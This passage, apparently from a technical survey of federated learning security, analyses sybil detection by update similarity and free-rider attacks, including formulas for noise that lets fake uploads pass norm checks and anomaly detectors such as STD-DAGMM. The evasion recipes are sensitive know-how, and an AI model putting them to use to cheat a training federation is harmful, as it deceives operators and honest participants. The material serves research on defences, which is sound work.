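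A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more sybils. To get one false match in 20 rounds, the server needs a false-match rate of 0.05 / 4,950, or about one in 100,000, per pair. Suppose cosines between honest clients are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and cosines between sybils around 0.4 with the same spread. Raising the threshold from 0.31 to 0.43 achieves this rate, but the server then catches only 40% of sybil pairs, down from 82%. A group of sybils is easier to catch than a single pair because five sybils form ten pairs, and one match is enough to start an investigation.

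A threshold for such a rare event is also hard to calibrate. The server would need about a million honest pairs to see it ten times, which takes about 200 rounds with 100 clients. Updates change over that many rounds, so the server would have to divide each distance by its round's median before pooling the distances. It could instead fit a curve to the bulk of the distances and extrapolate to the tail, where the fit is least reliable.

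Another remedy is to act only when the same pair matches repeatedly. If false matches are pure chance, a given pair matches in two consecutive rounds with probability 0.001², so the expected number of such pairs falls from 5 to 0.005. The cost is that sybils get an extra round of influence before the server acts. Repetition also does nothing for two honest clients with similar data, who match again and again for the same reason. (Comparing accumulated update histories raises the same problem in a stronger form.)

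Repeated matching also needs clients that return often. Charles and colleagues' Stack Overflow data have 342,477 training clients. If the server samples 50 per round, two particular clients are sampled together about once in 48 million rounds, but training lasted only 1,500 rounds. The method is realistic for a dozen hospitals that take part in every round, but not for a large population of phones.

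The server can also reduce the weight of matched clients instead of rejecting them. If a matched group shares the weight of one client, two honest clients matched by mistake each keep half their influence. Five sybils in one group also keep one client's weight between them, so this approach does less harm to honest clients than rejection but gives less protection against sybils.

### The sybil test in *Shielding Federated Learning*

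Wan and colleagues built their test on the finding that honest cosines fall towards zero. In each round $t$, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine between every pair of updates $g_t^j$ and $g_t^k$ from the clients it selected.
2. It draws a graph with one point per update and links two points if

$$\cos(g_t^j, g_t^k) \ge \max\{c_{max}\, e^{(1-t)/20},\; c_{min}\}$$

3. It finds the largest connected group, meaning the largest set of points that links join together, directly or through other points.
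4. It removes every member of that group from the round and records a mark against each, which makes the server less likely to select those clients later.

The constants $c_{max}$ and $c_{min}$ are the operator's estimates of the highest and lowest cosines. Wan and colleagues set them to 0.7 and 0.3 for MNIST and to 0.3 and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

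| Round | Threshold, MNIST | Threshold, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 23 to 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The threshold depends on the round number and the two constants, not on the cosines in that round. If honest cosines fall more slowly than the threshold, as they might with a low learning rate, the test starts to link honest clients. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so in the later rounds on CIFAR-10 the test links updates that are nearly perpendicular.

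Grouping updates through chains of matches makes this worse. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C are nothing alike. In a random graph with independent links, a large connected group appears once each point has more than one link on average. With 50 clients, that takes a false-match rate of only about 2% per pair. Above that rate, the largest group may consist mostly of honest clients, and the server would remove them and keep the sybils. The published procedure also sets no minimum group size, so, followed literally, it removes one client even when no two updates match. It removes only one group per round, so an adversary with two unrelated sets of copies loses only the larger set.

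Wan and colleagues report the final model's accuracy, but not how many sybils the test detected or how many honest clients it removed. They ran their system for 100 rounds with 50 clients holding non-IID data. Without an attack, it reached 76.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 77.02% for plain federated averaging, so any false alarms lowered accuracy only slightly. In one attack, all the malicious clients send the same update, a slightly shifted version of the honest average. With 48% of clients malicious, the system reached 73.68% accuracy, while the best of the five other defences reached 40.59%.

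This is a strong result against identical copies, but it is little evidence about the values 0.3 and 0.1, because identical copies have a cosine of exactly 1 and almost any threshold would have caught them. The accuracy figures also reflect the rest of the system, which includes a second filter for attackers who do not resemble each other and a preference for clients with good records.

Sniper, an earlier defence, uses a similar graph but treats closely linked uploads as honest. According to *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), it links uploads that lie within a set Euclidean distance and keeps the largest group in which every pair is linked. This suits cases where honest clients are similar and attackers are scattered, whereas Wan and colleagues' rule suits the reverse. Neither approach helps against an upload at an ordinary distance from the rest. Xu and colleagues tested a client that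 predicts the server's next step from past global models and sends the prediction instead of training. Sniper and FoolsGold both did worse than random guessing at detecting it.

### Honest clients that look like copies

False alarms are most likely to come from clients with overlapping data, such as two hospitals that treated the same patients or one person's phone and tablet. Suppose two clients hold $n$ examples each and share $m$ of them, and each takes one step on its whole dataset. Late in training, the gradients of different examples no longer share a common direction and are roughly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two updates is about $m/n$. An overlap of 30% would reach Wan and colleagues' final threshold for MNIST, and 10% would reach the one for CIFAR-10.

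Clients can also send similar updates without sharing any examples. *FedDAG* (2026) relies on this to group honest clients with similar data. Clients train alone for two rounds of ten steps, and the server compares their updates in pairs. A duplicate check would treat the same high similarity as evidence of copying. Fung and colleagues ran into this problem with KDDCup, a dataset of network traffic. With only one attacker, there were no sybils to find, but FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker, and accuracy on that client's data fell. They also varied the honest clients' data from a single class each to a uniform mixture of all classes. FoolsGold kept the attack success rate below 1% throughout, but that rate does not measure how many honest clients were given less weight.

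Very small datasets are mainly a problem for Euclidean distance. In Wan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, clients hold between 10 and 500 examples and make three passes over them. With batches of 10, say, the smallest client would take 3 steps and the largest 150. Two clients with little data would then lie close together because neither has moved far from the global model, even if their updates are perpendicular. Comparing cosines avoids this problem, but it does not help if the two clients hold a few near-identical examples, such as the same default settings or standard phrases.

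Compression also makes honest uploads more alike. Some clients save bandwidth by *quantising* their updates, or rounding each number to a coarse grid. If the grid has steps of 0.01, every entry smaller than 0.005 becomes zero, and late in training several honest clients may send exactly the same upload. Other clients send *sparse* updates, with only a few coordinates. The cosine between two random vectors with $k$ entries has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. With a million entries, the standard deviation is 0.001, and a cosine of 0.3 almost never occurs by chance. If all clients send the same 100 coordinates, the standard deviation rises to 0.1, and 100 clients would produce about six chance matches above 0.3 per round. If clients send compressed uploads, the server should therefore calibrate its threshold on compressed uploads.

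### Keeping one member of a group or none

Once the server finds a matched group, it can discard all the members or keep one. Discarding them all removes every sybil in the group, but it also lets an adversary who can see honest uploads remove honest clients by copying them. In the five-client example from the opening section, if A to D are honest and E sends a copy of D's update, the server discards both D and E.

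| Rule | Server's step (honest average: (0.50, −0.10)) |
|---|---|
| No check | (0.54, −0.06) |
| Keep one of D and E | (0.50, −0.10) |
| Keep neither | (0.43, −0.17) |

Discarding both uploads moves the step further from the honest average than having no check. The adversary has used one account to exclude one honest client, and if D is the only client with data on a rare disease, the model stops learning about that disease.

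Wan and colleagues tested their own defence against this trick. Half of the malicious clients sent one forged update, and the other half copied an honest client. With 20 malicious clients out of 50, all selected, the copies and their original form a group of 11, and the forged updates form a group of 10. The server removes the larger group, so it loses an honest client and all ten forged updates reach the second filter. With this share of attackers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.35%, about nine points below the level without an attack. On MNIST, the drop was about one point.

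Keeping any one member of a group restores the correct average when the copies are exact, but with near-duplicates the average depends on which member the server keeps. An adversary can submit a copy of D's update, altered by slightly less than the threshold, and hope that the server keeps it instead of the original. If $n$ equally weighted clients remain, this shifts the average by at most the threshold divided by $n$. The rule also leaves each group of sybils with one update in the average, so an adversary gains influence by splitting its accounts into several groups that do not match.

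If the server keeps one of the duplicates, it must also decide who gets credit when clients receive payment or the final model for taking part. Picking at random favours a copier that runs several accounts. Picking the earliest upload works only if the server can trust the arrival times. Projects that train language models on volunteers' machines have another option, because they assign the training data. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) lists copying another participant's upload and registering several times with identical uploads as separate attacks. Its system, Gauntlet, tests each upload on the data assigned to that participant and on random data. Over time, uploads from someone who did the assigned work should do better on the assigned data than on the random data, while a copier's should show almost no difference.

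*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports using Gauntlet, partly to filter out suspected copying, while training a 72-billion-parameter language model. On average, 24.4 participants were active per step and 16.9 contributed to the model. The difference includes participants excluded for any reason, including poor quality, so it does not measure how often copying occurred. A federated learning server cannot run Gauntlet's test without the clients' data.

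If clients send uploads over encrypted connections and nobody else can read them, most true matches will be sybils, and discarding the whole group is harder to exploit than keeping one upload. If uploads are public or might leak, it is safer to keep one and withhold any reward until the operator has worked out who did the training.

### Sybils in the calibration data

This assumes that the server calibrated on honest clients. If sybils were already present, the sample includes their short distances, and a low quantile is especially vulnerable to them. Among 100 clients, the 0.1% quantile is about the fifth-smallest of 4,950 distances. Four sybils form six pairs, enough to account for all five of the smallest distances. The threshold then falls to the sybils' own spacing, and the server flags only their closest pairs. With ten sybils, it would flag about five of their 45 pairs, and the share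 of all pairs flagged would match the false-alarm rate the operator had planned for.

A median is harder to manipulate. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* argues that malicious clients cannot control the median norm of past updates as long as most clients are honest. The median of pairwise distances needs more than an honest majority, because each sybil affects every pair it belongs to. With 30 sybils among 100 clients, fewer than half of the pairs (2,415 of 4,950) contain only honest clients. The sybils could raise the median by sending enormous updates during calibration, and a threshold tied to it would then flag honest clients. Comparing cosines instead of distances limits this attack.

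The server can calibrate the threshold using only accounts whose owners it has verified, but ten such accounts give only 45 pairs to compare. It can also simulate honest clients by dividing a public dataset into parts and training on each part from the current global model. This provides distances between non-duplicate uploads in every round, but it takes extra computation. The less the public data resembles the real clients' data, the less reliable these distances are. A random split will also miss the overlaps and unusual mixtures of data that cause many of the false alarms.

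## Uploads that repeat the global model

A server can catch an unchanged copy of the global model without calibrating anything, because the update has norm 0 and a client that trained almost never ends with exactly the model it started from. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, call sending such a copy *plain free-riding*. They show that if nobody checks, training still arrives, on average, at the model that the honest clients would have produced alone, and the free-rider receives it with everyone else.

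### Why training still converges

The proof follows a single parameter, on the assumption that the server averages each parameter independently of the others. It approximates each client's loss by a parabola around that client's own best value $w_k^*$, and treats the randomness of small batches as Gaussian noise. After one round of local training, honest client $k$ then uploads

$$w_{t+1}^k = w_k^* + a_k\,(w_t - w_k^*) + \rho_k\, \zeta$$

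where $a_k$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the distance to $w_k^*$ that remains after training, $\rho_k$ is the size of the batch noise and $\zeta$ is a standard normal variable. More passes over the data make $a_k$ smaller. If free-riders declare $n_F$ of the $n$ examples and return $w_t$, the server's average becomes

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k\ \text{honest}} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k + \frac{n_F}{n}\, w_t$$

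The last term pulls the model back towards where it was, which shortens every step but does not change the point where training settles. The expected honest updates cancel out at that point, so averaging in zero updates still gives zero.

Fraboni and colleagues also assume that training converges without free-riders, that at least one client is honest, that every client takes part in every round and that the noise level stays constant (they relax this last assumption later). A neural network's loss is not a parabola, so the theorem describes training close to one minimum. It does not rule out that free-riders change which minimum the model approaches. The comparison is with the honest clients alone, so the theorem also does not count the data that a free-rider could have contributed.

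Free-riders do cost time. In each round, the expected distance to the final model shrinks by the factor

$$q = \sum_{k\ \text{honest}} \frac{n_k}{n}\, a_k + \frac{n_F}{n}$$

Suppose that honest training leaves 90% of the remaining distance after each round ($q = 0.9$), so the model needs 6.6 rounds to get halfway. If free-riders declare half of all the examples, $q$ rises to 0.95 and getting halfway takes 13.5 rounds. If they declare 90% of the examples, it takes 69 rounds.

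*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) gives all clients equal weight because the server cannot verify the numbers they declare. One free-rider among ten clients then has a tenth of the weight, whatever it declares, although a party with several accounts can still accumulate more.

### The effect of the declared sample size

Even two entirely honest runs finish at slightly different parameters, because clients draw their batches at random. Fraboni and colleagues therefore calculate how much a run with plain free-riders differs from a run without them. With $n_H = n - n_F$ for the honest clients' examples, their formula for the long-run variance of the difference is

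$$\left[\frac{1}{n^2} + \frac{1}{n_H^2}\right] \frac{\sum_k (n_k \rho_k)^2}{1 - q^2}$$

with the sum taken over the honest clients. They conclude that the variance strictly increases with the number of examples that free-riders declare, and that it tends to infinity when the honest share becomes negligible. A free-rider who wants a good model should therefore declare little.

The table shows the formula's values for five honest clients, who train long enough for $a_k$ to be close to 0, and free-riders who each declare the same number of examples as an honest client. All values are multiples of $\sum_k (n_k \rho_k)^2 / n_H^2$.

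| Free-riders | Share of declared examples | Variance, published formula | Variance, each run worked out separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 45 | 90% | 5.32 | 1.05 |

The published value falls before it rises, and the rise appears to come from an error in the proof. Part of the variance comes from the run without free-riders, so it cannot depend on what free-riders declare. But the formula divides this part by $1 - q^2$ too, and $q$ depends on $n_F$. Since the batch noise in the two runs is independent, one can instead compute each run's variance separately and add the two. The total then falls steadily (last column), because smaller server steps average the batch noise over more rounds. The paper also reports smaller spikes in the training loss when free-riders took part, which fits a steady fall better than it fits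 the published formula. The result about the expected model is unaffected. Under these assumptions, a plain free-rider who declares a large dataset mostly delays the final model and does not make it noisier.

### Measured effects on the model

Fraboni and colleagues tested five honest clients with 1, 5 or 45 free-riders. Each free-rider declared the average number of examples that the honest clients held. The tasks were recognising MNIST digits, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works. To measure ordinary variation, they repeated training with only the honest clients 30 times from different starting parameters.

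On the Shakespeare data, with 20 passes per round, the final accuracy stayed within that variation for all three numbers of free-riders. The training loss fell slightly more slowly with five free-riders than in honest training, and with 45 it did not reach its minimum in any reasonable number of rounds. This delay did not affect the final accuracy because honest training reaches its final accuracy long before the loss stops falling. The reported results were similar for the other datasets and for FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises clients for moving far from the global model.

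In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) also found that convergence on non-IID CIFAR-10 data was slower with one, three or five free-riders among ten clients. An operator who watches only the global model's accuracy could easily miss a few free-riders, because the model still reaches about the expected accuracy, only later.

### Random numbers instead of zeros

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, call an all-zero update "trivial to detect" and describe fakes that are harder to detect. The simplest is an update filled with random numbers drawn uniformly from $-R$ to $R$. Its norm is about $R\sqrt{d/3}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, so the free-rider has to choose $R$ to match the norms of honest clients' updates.

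Lin and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 99 honest clients, one free-rider and a two-layer network of nearly 200,000 parameters. With $R = 0.0001$, the free-rider's upload has a norm of about 0.026, and its entries had a much smaller standard deviation than the honest clients' did. With $R = 0.001$, the norm is about 0.26, and when clients held similar data, the free-rider's standard deviation could hardly be distinguished from the others' after round 10. When the entries average about zero, their standard deviation is the norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so checking it amounts to checking the norm. Lin and colleagues assume that a free-rider could choose a suitable $R$ from earlier experience of training models.

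### Resending the last global step

A free-rider can avoid guessing by using what the server sends it. In the *delta-weights* attack, it subtracts the previous global model from the current one and submits the difference as its own update:

$$\tilde\Delta_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$$

In the five-client example from the opening section, the first round moved the model from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.5, 1.9), a step of (0.5, −0.1). In the second round, client E can repeat that step and upload (2.0, 1.8). Client E needs no data to do this, and the step points in a useful direction because it is the average of all the clients' first-round updates.

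Repeating the previous server step also slows training less than sending a zero update. If the free-rider holds a share $p$ of the weight, each server step is $1-p$ times the honest average plus $p$ times the previous step. Optimisers commonly use the same technique, called momentum. While the honest average stays roughly constant, the server's step grows back to full size, whereas zero updates keep it short. With a large $p$, the model may overshoot and swing back.

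The resent step tends to be too short, however. Take honest updates with a shared part of length $s$ and individual parts of length $e$, as in the section on thresholds. Averaging $n$ of them keeps the shared part but shrinks the individual ones, so

$$\text{norm of one honest update} = \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}, \qquad \text{norm of the average} = \sqrt{s^2 + e^2/n}$$

Early in training, with ten clients, $s = 3$ and $e = 1$, the norms are 3.16 and 3.02, which a server could hardly tell apart. Late in training, with $s = 0.1$ and $e = 1$, they are 1.00 and 0.33. Lin and colleagues found that the free-rider's standard deviation mostly overlapped with the honest clients' before round 10, which is consistent with the early case.

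Two features of training can expose the copy sooner. Some servers apply only a fraction of the average update in each round, which scales the resent step by the same fraction. At a fraction of 0.3, the standard deviation of the free-rider's update was much smaller than everyone else's, although a free-rider who knows the fraction can divide by it. The attack also requires two consecutive global models. If clients participate only occasionally, a free-rider's last two models may be several rounds apart, so their difference contains several steps. In a test with random participation, the updates from 20 free-riders had far larger standard deviations than the honest ones.

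### Adding noise to the resent step

The delta-weights attack has a more basic weakness when several clients use it. They all subtract the same two models, so they all send the same update, and even a comparison of hashes exposes them. Lin and colleagues therefore added independent Gaussian noise to each copy:

$$\tilde\Delta_t = w_t - w_{t-1} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise also supplies the missing length. Of the noise levels they tried on their MNIST network, a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter was among the best for the free-rider, giving updates about as widely spread as honest ones. They used it for a single free-rider and for 20 free-riders among 100 clients. Nakamura gives the same reason for adding noise and notes that free-riders may also coordinate their uploads. (Noise that several accounts design together, so that it cancels in the average, is a trick for sybils.)

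Zhu, Shu and colleagues published a version in 2021 that calculates how much noise to add. As Recasens and colleagues describe it, the attack takes the last global step, rescales it to follow the recent change in step length, and adds noise of norm

$$\varphi = \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert \sqrt{\frac{n^2}{n + (n^2 - n)\,c} - 1}$$

where $c$ is the expected cosine between two honest updates. The expression under the root follows from the two norms above, and the noise fills exactly the gap between them. With ten clients and a cosine of 0.01, it is 2.9 times as long as the step itself. At that stage, most of the fake upload is noise. The attacker estimates $c$ from past global models by a formula that assumes IID data, so the estimate is less reliable when clients' data differ.

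### Noise that shrinks over the rounds

Fraboni and colleagues' own disguise drops the resent step and adds noise directly to the current global model:

$$\tilde w_{t+1} = w_t + \varphi(t)\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varphi(t) = \sigma\, t^{-\gamma}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ holds an independent standard normal value for every parameter, $\sigma$ sets the initial scale and $\gamma$ sets how fast the noise shrinks. The resulting update resembles Lin and colleagues' random numbers, except that the free-rider measures the scale and lets it decay. The decay imitates honest clients' updates, which usually get smaller as the model improves.

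Ideally, the noise would match the batch noise $\rho_k$ of a real client. But $\rho_k$ depends on the curvature of the client's loss and on how much its gradients vary, and a free-rider without data cannot measure either. Instead, it takes the first server step, $w_1 - w_0$, fits a single zero-mean normal distribution to all the entries, and uses the standard deviation as $\sigma$. Fraboni and colleagues tested noise levels of $\sigma$ and $3\sigma$, with $\gamma$ set to 0.5, 1 or 2. Tripling the noise made no noticeable difference to the final model.

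The noise does not stop convergence, because it averages zero and earlier noise fades as honest clients keep pulling the model back. The server first multiplies each round's noise by the free-rider's share of the weight, and every later round multiplies what is left by $q$. For a single free-rider with constant noise $\varphi$, the contributions from all past rounds form a geometric series, which adds

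$$\frac{(n_F/n)^2}{1 - q^2}\, \varphi^2$$

to the variance of each parameter. Suppose one free-rider joins five honest clients of the same size, whose training leaves 90% of the distance after each round. Then $q$ is 0.917 and the added variance is $0.17\varphi^2$, so the model wobbles with a standard deviation of $0.42\varphi$, less than half of the noise in a single upload. Unlike the batch noise of honest clients, this term grows with the declared sample size.

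If the free-rider's noise and the honest clients' batch noise both decay to zero, the variance does too, and the free-rider ends up with the honest clients' model. In practice, the honest clients' noise may level off above zero, because one model rarely fits every client's data perfectly. A free-rider would then have to let its own noise level off at a similar size, and some variance would remain.

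The decay rate $\gamma$ is the hard part to guess. At round 50, the noise is 14% of its initial size with $\gamma = 0.5$, 2% with $\gamma = 1$, and 0.04% with $\gamma = 2$. If honest updates settle at a tenth of their initial norm, a free-rider who started at the same norm and chose $\gamma = 1$ falls below them after round 10. A norm check can detect the free-rider from then on.

A client that has trained honestly before knows the norm of its own real updates, which gives it a better guide. Nakamura studies clients that train honestly for the first two rounds and then stop. He argues that this could happen in collaborations between organisations when budgets, priorities or competitive relations change.

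### Noise needed to pass a norm check

Suppose the server rejects every update whose norm is below a cut-off $c$. A free-rider adds independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to each of $d$ parameters. The expected squared norm of the noise is $d\tau^2$, so its norm is close to $\tau\sqrt{d}$, and it reaches the cut-off when

$$\tau \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a model with one million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is 1,000, so the noise per parameter needs a standard deviation of only a thousandth of the cut-off, or 0.001 if $c = 1$. With the same cut-off, it would be about 0.00013 for AlexNet, an image classifier with 62 million parameters that Recasens and colleagues used.

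The norm of the noise varies between draws with a standard deviation of about $\tau/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.07% of $c$ for a million parameters, so a free-rider that sets its noise 1% higher than necessary will practically always pass. It does not need to know $c$ exactly. It can aim for the norm of a typical honest update, because the server cannot raise the cut-off above that norm without rejecting about half of the honest clients.

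By the same arithmetic, the disguise does little damage. With five equally weighted clients, averaging shrinks the noise to a fifth of its size, or 0.0002 per parameter. Before averaging, the noise has norm 1, but it is spread over a million directions, so its component along any particular one, such as the honest clients' average step, is typically 0.001. A free-rider can do even less harm by adding $c$ to a single parameter that has no effect on predictions, such as the weight on an always-black pixel.

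### What a norm check still catches

Recasens and colleagues tested a norm check against three of these disguises. Their version flags any client whose norm is more than one standard deviation from the round's mean. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that are free-riders with the share of free-riders that are flagged. A perfect check scores 1. The table shows average scores from tests in which eight clients, one of them a free-rider, train AlexNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

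| Disguise | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, strongly non-IID | CIFAR-100, IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model plus decaying noise | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Resent step plus noise | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Resent step plus noise of calculated length | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The first two disguises were easy to spot on IID data because their noise was the wrong size. Recasens and colleagues based its size on the standard deviation of the previous global step, which averaging has already shortened, as calculated above. Noise of the calculated length was harder to detect on IID data, for which its formula was designed. The high scores therefore show that free-riders often misjudge the scale, but are little evidence of how easily one that gets it right would be detected. In a larger test on IID data, with a small network and 100 clients, ten of them free-riders, the scores dropped to 0.80, 0.62 and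 0.60.

The relative cut-off causes some of the errors. Like the cut-offs in the section on thresholds, it flags somebody in almost every round, even if every client is honest. It also fails when most clients are free-riders. If six out of ten clients return the global model and the other four send updates of norm 1, the mean norm is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Only the four honest clients are more than one standard deviation from the mean, so the server flags them and misses the free-riders. Recasens and colleagues excluded such cases for this reason. A fixed lower limit on the norm would catch all six free-riders.

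A norm check is therefore worth including, since the server only has to compute one norm per client. It removes unchanged copies and the zeros that stand in for crashed machines, so the server's steps return to full length. It applies to each round separately, so past honest training doesn't exempt a client that has stopped. To pass the check, other free-riders have to estimate the size of an honest update and keep matching it as it changes. To detect the ones that succeed, a server has to examine more than the norm, as STD-DAGMM, weight-evolution tests and FRIDA do in different ways.

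### Honest clients with small updates

Honest updates shrink late in training, so a fixed cut-off can end up rejecting everyone. Tying the cut-off to the median norm of recent rounds prevents this, but it can still reject clients whose updates are small compared with everyone else's.

Honest clients can also upload models that are close to the global model. Some have a low learning rate or little data, and FedProx's penalty discourages every client that uses it from moving far from the global model. Coarse rounding can even turn an honest update into zeros, which makes the client look like a free-rider that returns the global model unchanged.

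Other clients have small updates because the global model already suits their data. In Fraboni and colleagues' model, the expected update of client $k$ is $(1 - a_k)(w_k^* - w_t)$, proportional to the distance between the client's best value and the global one. Clients with typical data have best values closest to the global one, so their updates shrink first, while clients with unusual data keep sending large updates.

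Suppose a model has one parameter, and five honest clients with equal weights would settle at 17, 19, 19, 19 and 26 if they trained alone. The global model has converged to their average, 20. If each client trains fully from there, the updates are −3, −1, −1, −1 and 6, which add up to zero and would leave the model at 20. But a server that rejects updates smaller than 2 in magnitude discards those from the three clients at 19 as free-riding. The remaining two updates average 1.5, so the model moves to 21.5, further from the three clients it fitted best.

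## Recognising copies hidden by noise

A free-rider who adds the right amount of noise passes a norm check, and a lazy client who adds noise to another client's upload can pass a comparison of uploads. To catch them, the server needs evidence other than distance. Researchers have looked for this evidence in the statistical shape of an update, the path the weights took during training, traces of the training data, and hidden marks that a copier unknowingly copies with the upload.

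### Unusual updates and autoencoders

Lin and colleagues began with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each update into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the original from them. It trains on all clients' updates, so it should learn the patterns that most of them share and reconstruct a fake badly. In a test with 100 clients, however, a free-rider who sent random numbers between −0.0001 and 0.0001 had the smallest reconstruction error of all, probably because the numbers were so small that even a poor reconstruction was only slightly off.

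They had more success with DAGMM, an existing anomaly detector that adds a second step. For each update it collects the compressed version, the Euclidean distance between the update and its reconstruction, and the cosine between the two. It then fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of several bell-shaped densities, to these short vectors. Each vector $z$ receives an energy

$$E(z) = -\log \sum_k \phi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

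where $\phi_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the weight, centre and spread of bell $k$. The energy is high where there are few other clients, so the server flags the highest values.

DAGMM detected uploads of random numbers whether or not clients held similar data. It missed a re-sent global step early in training when the server applied only about 30% of the average update. The re-sent step was then short but pointed the same way as honest updates. Lin and colleagues therefore added the standard deviation of the update's entries to the vector and called the result STD-DAGMM.

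When the free-rider added noise to a resent step, plain DAGMM failed, but STD-DAGMM still gave the free-rider the highest energy in both rounds examined, 5 and 80. This is surprising because the noise was set to match honest clients' standard deviations, the one feature that STD-DAGMM adds. The experiment used a single free-rider and a two-layer network trained on MNIST. With 20 free-riders among 100 clients, no threshold separated them from the honest clients, and detection got worse as the number of free-riders grew.

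Later tests also found that STD-DAGMM fails when free-riders are numerous. Recasens and colleagues ran it with 100 clients and a small network on CIFAR-10. With ten free-riders, its F1 scores against three disguises were 0.63, 0.29 and 0.71. With 40, it scored at most 0.05, so it caught almost none of them. A plain norm check scored between 0.55 and 0.86 in the same tests. One likely reason is that a large group of similar fakes gets its own bell curve in the mixture, which gives its members low energies, so the detector doesn't flag them.

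It is also unclear what data to train the detector on. Nakamura trained it beforehand on honest updates, then redistributed the data among clients before the test. With one free-rider among ten clients and IID MNIST data, the detector scored 0.22 against a resent step and 0.34 when noise was added to the step. He suggests that the change in clients' data partly explains the poor result, and a real federation whose data change over time would have the same problem. Recasens and colleagues instead trained the detector on each round's updates. This requires no updates known to be honest, but it took 16.6 seconds per round for 100 clients, compared with 0.19 seconds for simple statistics such as the norm.

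### Counting how often each weight changes

A free-rider can imitate the result of training more easily than the steps that lead to it. In *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore ask each client to record how the network's second-to-last layer changes during local training. After each local pass, the client measures how far every weight in that layer has moved and adds 1 to the count of each weight that moved more than average. It uploads the table of counts, called the *weight-evolving-frequency matrix*, along with its model.

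Take a layer with four weights and a client that makes three passes.

| Pass | Size of change in each weight | Average | Weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

The counts are (3, 1, 0, 0). A free-rider who fabricates only the final model has one change to work from, so they must use the same answer for all three passes. Each of their counts is therefore either 0 or 3.

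The server compares the matrices with each other. For client $i$, let $\text{Dis}_i$ and $\text{Cos}_i$ be the average Euclidean distance and cosine between its matrix and the others, and let $\text{Avg}_i$ be the average count in its matrix. With bars for the averages over all clients, the deviation score is

$$\text{Dev}_i = \frac{|\text{Dis}_i - \overline{\text{Dis}}|}{\sum_j |\text{Dis}_j - \overline{\text{Dis}}|} + \frac{|\text{Cos}_i - \overline{\text{Cos}}|}{\sum_j |\text{Cos}_j - \overline{\text{Cos}}|} + \frac{|\text{Avg}_i - \overline{\text{Avg}}|}{\sum_j |\text{Avg}_j - \overline{\text{Avg}}|}$$

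The server adds up each client's matrices over the rounds so that differences grow. It flags every client whose score is within 0.05 of the highest, and from then on it trains separate global models for the flagged clients and the rest. It needs no data of its own and no training beforehand.

Chen and colleagues measured the best accuracy a free-rider could get from the model it received. The table shows their results for IID data when one of ten clients is a free-rider that resends the last global step.

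| Dataset | No defence | With the frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.05% | 9.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.45% | 9.42% |
| GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign) | 94.65% | 35.27% |
| ADULT (income above or below a limit) | 78.92% | 61.26% |
| BANK (whether a customer buys a deposit) | 84.63% | 63.52% |

The free-rider did no better than guessing on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It did better on the other datasets, possibly because it kept what it had received before the server detected it. The server detected resent steps in round 3 and the simpler disguises in round 1. Training took 23.8% longer on average.

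The test also kept free-riders from getting good models when they made up nine of the ten clients. The server keeps a separate model for each group, so it only has to tell the groups apart. Even if it mistakes the single honest client for the free-rider because that client is the outlier, the actual free-riders still train only among themselves. But like other relative cut-offs, this one flags at least one client in every round, even if all the clients are honest.

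Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive free-rider that splits its fake update into local passes and adds noise to each. It obtained at most 24.2% accuracy on MNIST and 21.53% on CIFAR-10. But all their free-riders cheated from the first round, when a client has no earlier global models and so cannot resend a step. Their first few matrices may therefore have revealed them.

### Clients that stop training

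Nakamura tested the same defence against clients that trained honestly for two rounds and then stopped. Their earlier, genuine matrices stayed in the running total and hid the later fakes. With three free-riders among ten clients and IID MNIST data, the test scored 0.20 against a resent step with noise. Using only the current round's matrix raised the score to 0.93. Against a resent step without noise, the score was 0.20 with either the running total or the current matrix alone.

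He then built a stronger disguise, the *adaptive WEF-camouflage attack*. The free-rider starts from the global model and invents a path with as many steps as honest clients take:

$$w^{(t)} = w^{(t-1)} + \frac{w_T - w_{T-1}}{e} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

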